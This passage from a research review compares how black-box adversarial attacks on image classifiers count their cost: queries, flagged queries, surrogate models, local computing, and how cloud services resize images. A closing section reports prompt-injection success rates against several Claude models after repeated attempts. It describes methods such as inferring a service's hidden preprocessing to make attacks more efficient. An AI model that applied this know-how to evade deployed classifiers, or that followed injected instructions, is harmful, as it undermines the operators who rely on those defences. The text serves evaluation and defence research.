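| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 2,970 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 9.97 | 6.23 |

Adapting the attack makes little difference when the two kinds of query cost nearly the same. At a cost of 2, it made GeoDA slightly worse, raising the distance from 2.80 to 2.93. At a cost of 100, it cut HopSkipJump's distance by more than half.

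Salmani and colleagues report a reduction of up to 40% in the size of the change for the same cost. An attacker who needs a change of a fixed size could save more or less than 40% of that cost.

They also compared their attacks with the HopSkipJump variant by Debenedetti and colleagues on a ResNet-50. All four of their adapted attacks found smaller changes for the same weighted query count, both when each flagged query had a weight of 10,000 or 100,000 and when only flagged queries counted. The earlier variant was designed for that last case. The number of flagged queries an attack needs is therefore an upper bound, like the total number of queries, and a better attack can lower it.

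### Work done away from the target

Many attacks reduce their query counts by doing more work on the attacker's own computers. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. They found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that assume the attacker has less access or information.

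One example is ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models to choose its test directions. Its developers compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first made candidate images on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the original images whose candidates had failed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
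|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF with four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with four surrogates | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, ODS-RGF appeared almost twice as efficient as Square Attack. With equal resources, Square Attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. The surrogates reduced Square Attack's query count about 20-fold, although the target model had not changed.

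Surrogates are easy to get for ImageNet because researchers have published many networks trained on it. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) points out that surrogates are often scarce for new or specialised kinds of data. An attacker may then have to train several networks from scratch, which can greatly increase the computation the attack needs.

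An attacker can also train a surrogate on the target's outputs, but this takes queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 network. That adds at least 4,000 queries per image if the attacker attacks 1,000 images, or at least 4 per image for a million images. Any per-image average that includes these training queries therefore depends on how many images the attacker plans to attack.

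Using a surrogate also takes computing time. BASES, the attack from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), uses the target's outputs to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. With 20 surrogates, it searches over 20 weights instead of the 150,528 numbers in the cat photograph. But each new set of weights requires another white-box attack on all the surrogates. If that attack takes ten gradient steps, the attacker makes 200 forward and 200 backward passes for one query to the target.

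*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the target's answers help this kind of attack. The eight methods it lists used between 3 and 20 surrogates in their original papers. *TransferBench* ran such methods in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some with robust targets and some with surrogates unlike the target. It also included simple baselines that don't use the answers to improve the attack.

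Adjusting the surrogates' weights helped little or not at all. An attacker did better by weighting all the surrogates equally and querying the target only to check whether the image had worked. Brau and colleagues attribute most of the differences in success to how similar the surrogates were to the target.

For these attacks, a low query count mostly shows that the attacker had suitable surrogates. This doesn't apply to attacks such as Square Attack with surrogates, which use the target model's outputs to keep changing the image after the first candidate fails.

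### Local running time

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time as well as by queries. They ran a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all earlier answers before choosing each query. Against Inception v3, it succeeded more often than RayS after the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same amount of time because it needs hardly any computing between queries. An attacker with a strict query limit would choose the Bayesian attack, and one with unlimited access to a model on their own machine would choose RayS.

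The same problem affects transfer attacks, which search only on surrogate models. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of iterations. With equal iterations, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But it ran almost twice as fast, and it did better when Suya and colleagues gave both attacks 30 minutes per batch of five images. With more iterations than usual, MIDI-FGSM's targeted success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

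The attacker can't easily tell when to stop this local search. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still rising. The time reported for a transfer attack may therefore depend on a stopping point that the evaluator could choose only by looking at the target's results.

Running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so it is hard to compare between laboratories. The number of forward and backward passes is easier to compare, but it leaves out work such as fitting the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation.

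### What to list instead of one number

A comparison between attackers with different kinds of access should list these costs separately, next to the success rate and the perturbation budget.

| Cost | What to report |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the attacker gets labels, top scores, all scores or gradients |
| Queries per image | Flagged queries and other queries as separate counts |
| Waiting | How often the attack has to wait for an answer before it can continue, and its largest batch |
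| One-off queries | Queries to the target before the first attack, for example to train a surrogate or choose settings |
| Surrogates and data | The number and type of surrogates, their similarity to the target, and the success rate without using the target's answers |
| Local computing | Forward and backward passes through the attacker's own models, and running time on named hardware |

If two attackers have the same access and achieve the same success, the one with lower figures in every row has the more efficient attack, however the rows are weighted. One of the RayS variants by Debenedetti and colleagues comes close to this standard. It cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and other queries by 8% compared with the original, so it is more efficient at every penalty ratio. The HopSkipJump variant makes fewer queries of one kind and more of the other, so an evaluator who calls it more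 efficient has to state the penalty ratio. An operator with different rules can then redo the calculation.

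## Whether laboratory query counts hold on deployed systems

Researchers measure most query counts on a network running on their own computer, where an attack can pass pixel values directly to the model. A commercial service accepts an image file, usually resizes it, and takes half a second or more to return a result. Standard attacks perform worse under these conditions, but an attacker who works out how the service prepares images can recover most of the lost performance.

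### Mistakes that make attacks look better

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström argue in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) that attacks are less effective against cloud services than research papers suggest. Their longer paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), describes three common mistakes in earlier tests.

1. Ignoring the file format. Many tests add the perturbation directly to the numbers that the model receives. Attackers usually send services such as Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, a commercial image tagger, a JPEG file, and JPEG compression can remove part of a fine perturbation.
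2. Sending impossible pictures. While Bandits estimates gradients, it doesn't keep its test pictures within the valid range, so some brightness values fall below 0 or above 255. No real service would accept them.
3. Changing the picture after resizing. This assumes that the attacker knows the model's input size. Photographs are usually larger, so a real attacker has more values to search.

Wu and colleagues built a cloud service, DeepAPI, which runs VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. They compared attacks on local models with attacks through DeepAPI, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack succeeded less often through the service and needed more queries. The success rate of Bandits also fell significantly, probably because resizing skips many pixels of a large picture, and changing those pixels gives no information about the gradient. SimBA succeeded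 on only about 5% of images in either setting, so its success rate could not have fallen much.

Wu and colleagues show the size of these drops only in charts. They report a sample of 1,000 images, but also say that 100 images took 120 hours on DeepAPI and that 1,000 could take over 50 days, so it is unclear how many images they sent to the service for this comparison.

DeepAPI runs public networks, so the experiment tests the effect of file formats and resizing but not the robustness of a commercial classifier. Wu and colleagues also used standard attacks with no step for determining how the service resized its images.

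### Small tests on commercial services

Tests on commercial classifiers have used very few images. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision with an altered photograph of two skiers. Juuti, Atli and Asokan estimate in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) that the attack took about 20,000 queries.

Juuti and colleagues attacked the same photograph using about ten surrogate models. In January 2019, they needed about 400 queries with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. By May, they needed about 500 on average, even with twice the budget (0.10). The picture that had fooled the service in 2017 no longer worked by March 2019. A query count for a live service can therefore go out of date within months because the operator changes the model, even if attacks stay the same.

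The 400 queries are also far more than the attack needed in the laboratory. On four public ImageNet networks with the same perturbation budget, one version of it succeeded on 75% to 96% of images, with medians of 11 to 14 queries. Google trained its model on private data with different labels, so the surrogates probably resembled it less. In the May test, Juuti and colleagues also queried the service about every intermediate picture, which alone took at least 40 queries. One photograph is not enough to tell how much each difference contributed.

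*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 attacks against Imagga on 20 images, with a limit of 500 queries per image. It also tested them on four local ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10,000. The table shows five of the attacks, including the paper's own CG-Attack, which uses surrogates. The medians cover only successful attacks.

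| Attack | Success on Imagga | Median queries | Success on local networks | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 30% | 361 | 82–91% | 586–664 |
| SignHunter | 50% | 71 | 100% | 48–124 |
| TREMBA | 65% | 51 | 97–100% | 81–131 |
| SimBA | 70% | 96 | 93–99% | 245–766 |
| CG-Attack | 85% | 21 | 97–100% | 1–21 |

NES and SimBA have lower median query counts on Imagga than on the local networks, mostly because the lower query limit there cut off their longer attacks. SignHunter allows a fairer comparison. It succeeded on at least half of the images within 124 queries on every local network, but needed up to 500 queries to succeed on half on Imagga.

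Part of this difference arises because Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it removed all three of the original top labels from the list Imagga returns. The sample is also too small to rank the better attacks. CG-Attack succeeded on 17 images and TREMBA on 13, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Hidden resizing and cropping

If an attacker sends a photograph 1,024 pixels on a side and the service shrinks it to 224 by keeping one pixel from each small block, the classifier receives 50,176 of the 1,048,576 pixels, or less than 5%. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads every test change over the whole photograph, so most of each change falls on discarded pixels. Queries that differ only in those pixels return the same answer and are wasted.

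The final perturbation is also larger than necessary. If it is spread evenly, its ℓ2 length has to grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1024^2}{224^2}}\approx 4.6$$

to have the same effect on the pixels that remain.

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured almost exactly this increase. They ran HopSkipJump on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with different kinds of preprocessing, the steps that prepare a picture for the classifier. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance for untargeted attacks.

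| Preprocessing | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round colours to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Sitawarin and colleagues describe the loss as up to sevenfold, which matches the row for bilinear resizing. This figure measures the size of the change to the picture and can't be converted into a query ratio, because more queries don't close the gap. In a targeted test with another attack, the distance stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attacker never reached the informed attacker's distance. If the perturbation budget lies between those two distances, an uninformed attack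 may fail on a typical image however many queries it makes.

For cropping and resizing, an attacker who knows the preprocessing can run the usual attack at the classifier's own image size, then calculate the smallest change to the original photograph that produces the same image after preprocessing. For rounding and JPEG compression, the attacker favours test directions that the preprocessing doesn't remove.

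An attacker who knows the preprocessing recovers nearly all of the loss for cropping and for resizing that keeps single pixels. The remaining gap for bilinear resizing may be unavoidable, because each pixel in the small picture is a weighted average of up to four original pixels. If the four weights are equal, raising the average by one step means raising all four pixels by one step, so a change of length 1 in the small picture requires a change of length 2 in the original. The main exception is neural compression, where the informed attacker still needed a change more than four times as large as without preprocessing.

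Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that learning the preprocessing matters more than using a stronger attack. Their results support this for resizing but not for cropping, where HopSkipJump did better without knowledge of the crop (4.2) than Sign-OPT did with it (5.8). All of these tests use the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, changing pixels that the preprocessing discards doesn't reduce how much the other pixels can change, so an attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing should be hurt mainly by wasted queries.

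An attacker can identify the preprocessing by guessing and checking. The attacker starts with two almost identical pictures that receive different labels, then changes both in ways that the guessed preprocessing would erase. If a label changes, the guess is wrong. If neither label changes over repeated tests, the guess is probably right. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with ten randomly chosen models in each experiment. Identifying a common resizing method took about 49 queries on average, a crop 52, and a JPEG setting 70. When the resized picture could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632.

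The attacker has to do this only once per service, so even 632 queries, spread over 100 pictures, add about six per picture. A count measured directly on the network may therefore be a fair estimate for an informed attacker, but far too low for someone who runs a standard attack on large photographs.

### What the queries cost in money and time

Juuti and colleagues put the cost of their Google attack at about $0.60 per example in 2019, compared with $26 for the earlier one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, a general model that can also label pictures, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Tokens are the small units in which the company charges for text and images. If a small picture with a short instruction takes 300 tokens and the answer takes 5, one query costs $0.0026.

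Wu and colleagues measured an average of 0.45 seconds per query to Google Cloud Vision. The table combines these figures with query counts from ResNet-50 tests and Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute. It only converts the ResNet-50 counts, since fooling Claude or Google's classifier might take more or fewer queries.

| Queries | Where the count comes from | Cost | Time, one query at a time | Time at 1,800 a minute |
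|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | DPAttack, median | $0.10 | 17 seconds | 1 second |
| 328 | RayS | $0.85 | 2.4 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 3,591 | HopSkipJump | $9.34 | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | Common query budget | $26 | 74 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,200,000 | Boundary Attack until it converges | $3,120 | 6 days | 11 hours |

RayS and HopSkipJump reached the same distance with very different numbers of queries, but the difference costs about $8.50 per picture. An attacker who needs one adversarial example would hardly notice that, but for 1,000 pictures it comes to about $8,500. These figures exclude any penalty for flagged queries.

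Sending several queries at once saves more time on some services than on others. With 20 queries sent at once, the average time per query fell to 0.06 seconds at Google but only from 1.69 to 1.10 seconds at Imagga, where 20 took about twice as long as 10. On DeepAPI, Wu and colleagues cut the total attack time roughly fivefold by attacking several images in parallel, without a significant change in success rates or query counts.

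Slow responses also help explain why tests on live services are so small. The Imagga test by Feng and colleagues could have used up to 110,000 queries, which would take 52 hours at 1.69 seconds each.

### Repeated attempts on language models

Language model developers publish a related measure for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. They report how often at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, which gives a few points on a success-at-budget curve.

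An attempt is usually much larger than a query to an image classifier. It can cover a whole task in which the model reads documents, uses software and makes many decisions, and it succeeds if the model carries out the hidden instruction. A task with 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.48 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, so 100 attempts cost $48. In a real attack, the person using the model would normally pay this, not the attacker. The attacker may also never see the model's output, whereas HopSkipJump and Square Attack need the answer to every query.

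The table shows published results for four of Anthropic's Claude models. The last column gives $1-(1-p)^k$, which would be the success rate after $k$ attempts if every attempt were independent and had the same chance $p$ of success.

| Model and test | After 1 attempt | After more attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
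| | | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Gray Swan is a security company. The results for the last two models come from the Japanese news site TechFeed.

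Wherever any attack succeeded, repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, just as some images are. The success rate after one attempt is therefore a poor predictor of the rate after 100.

Attack success depends on the type of task as well as the number of attempts. In the coding test, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, but in the graphical interface, attackers got through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. For browser agents based on Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded is a stricter measure than this share of individual attempts.

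Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, has the best results of the four models on tests where at least one attack succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the model will encounter, up to 2.3% of the scenarios it encounters could still be vulnerable to the tested attacks, at 95% confidence.

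The fall from 33.6% after 10 attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% after 15 for Opus 5 doesn't measure the improvement between the models, because the tests differ. TechFeed reports that the newer test, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Comparing developers is harder still. In its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a robustness score for known attacks on one type of connection to outside data. A higher score is better, which VentureBeat notes is the reverse of an attack success rate.
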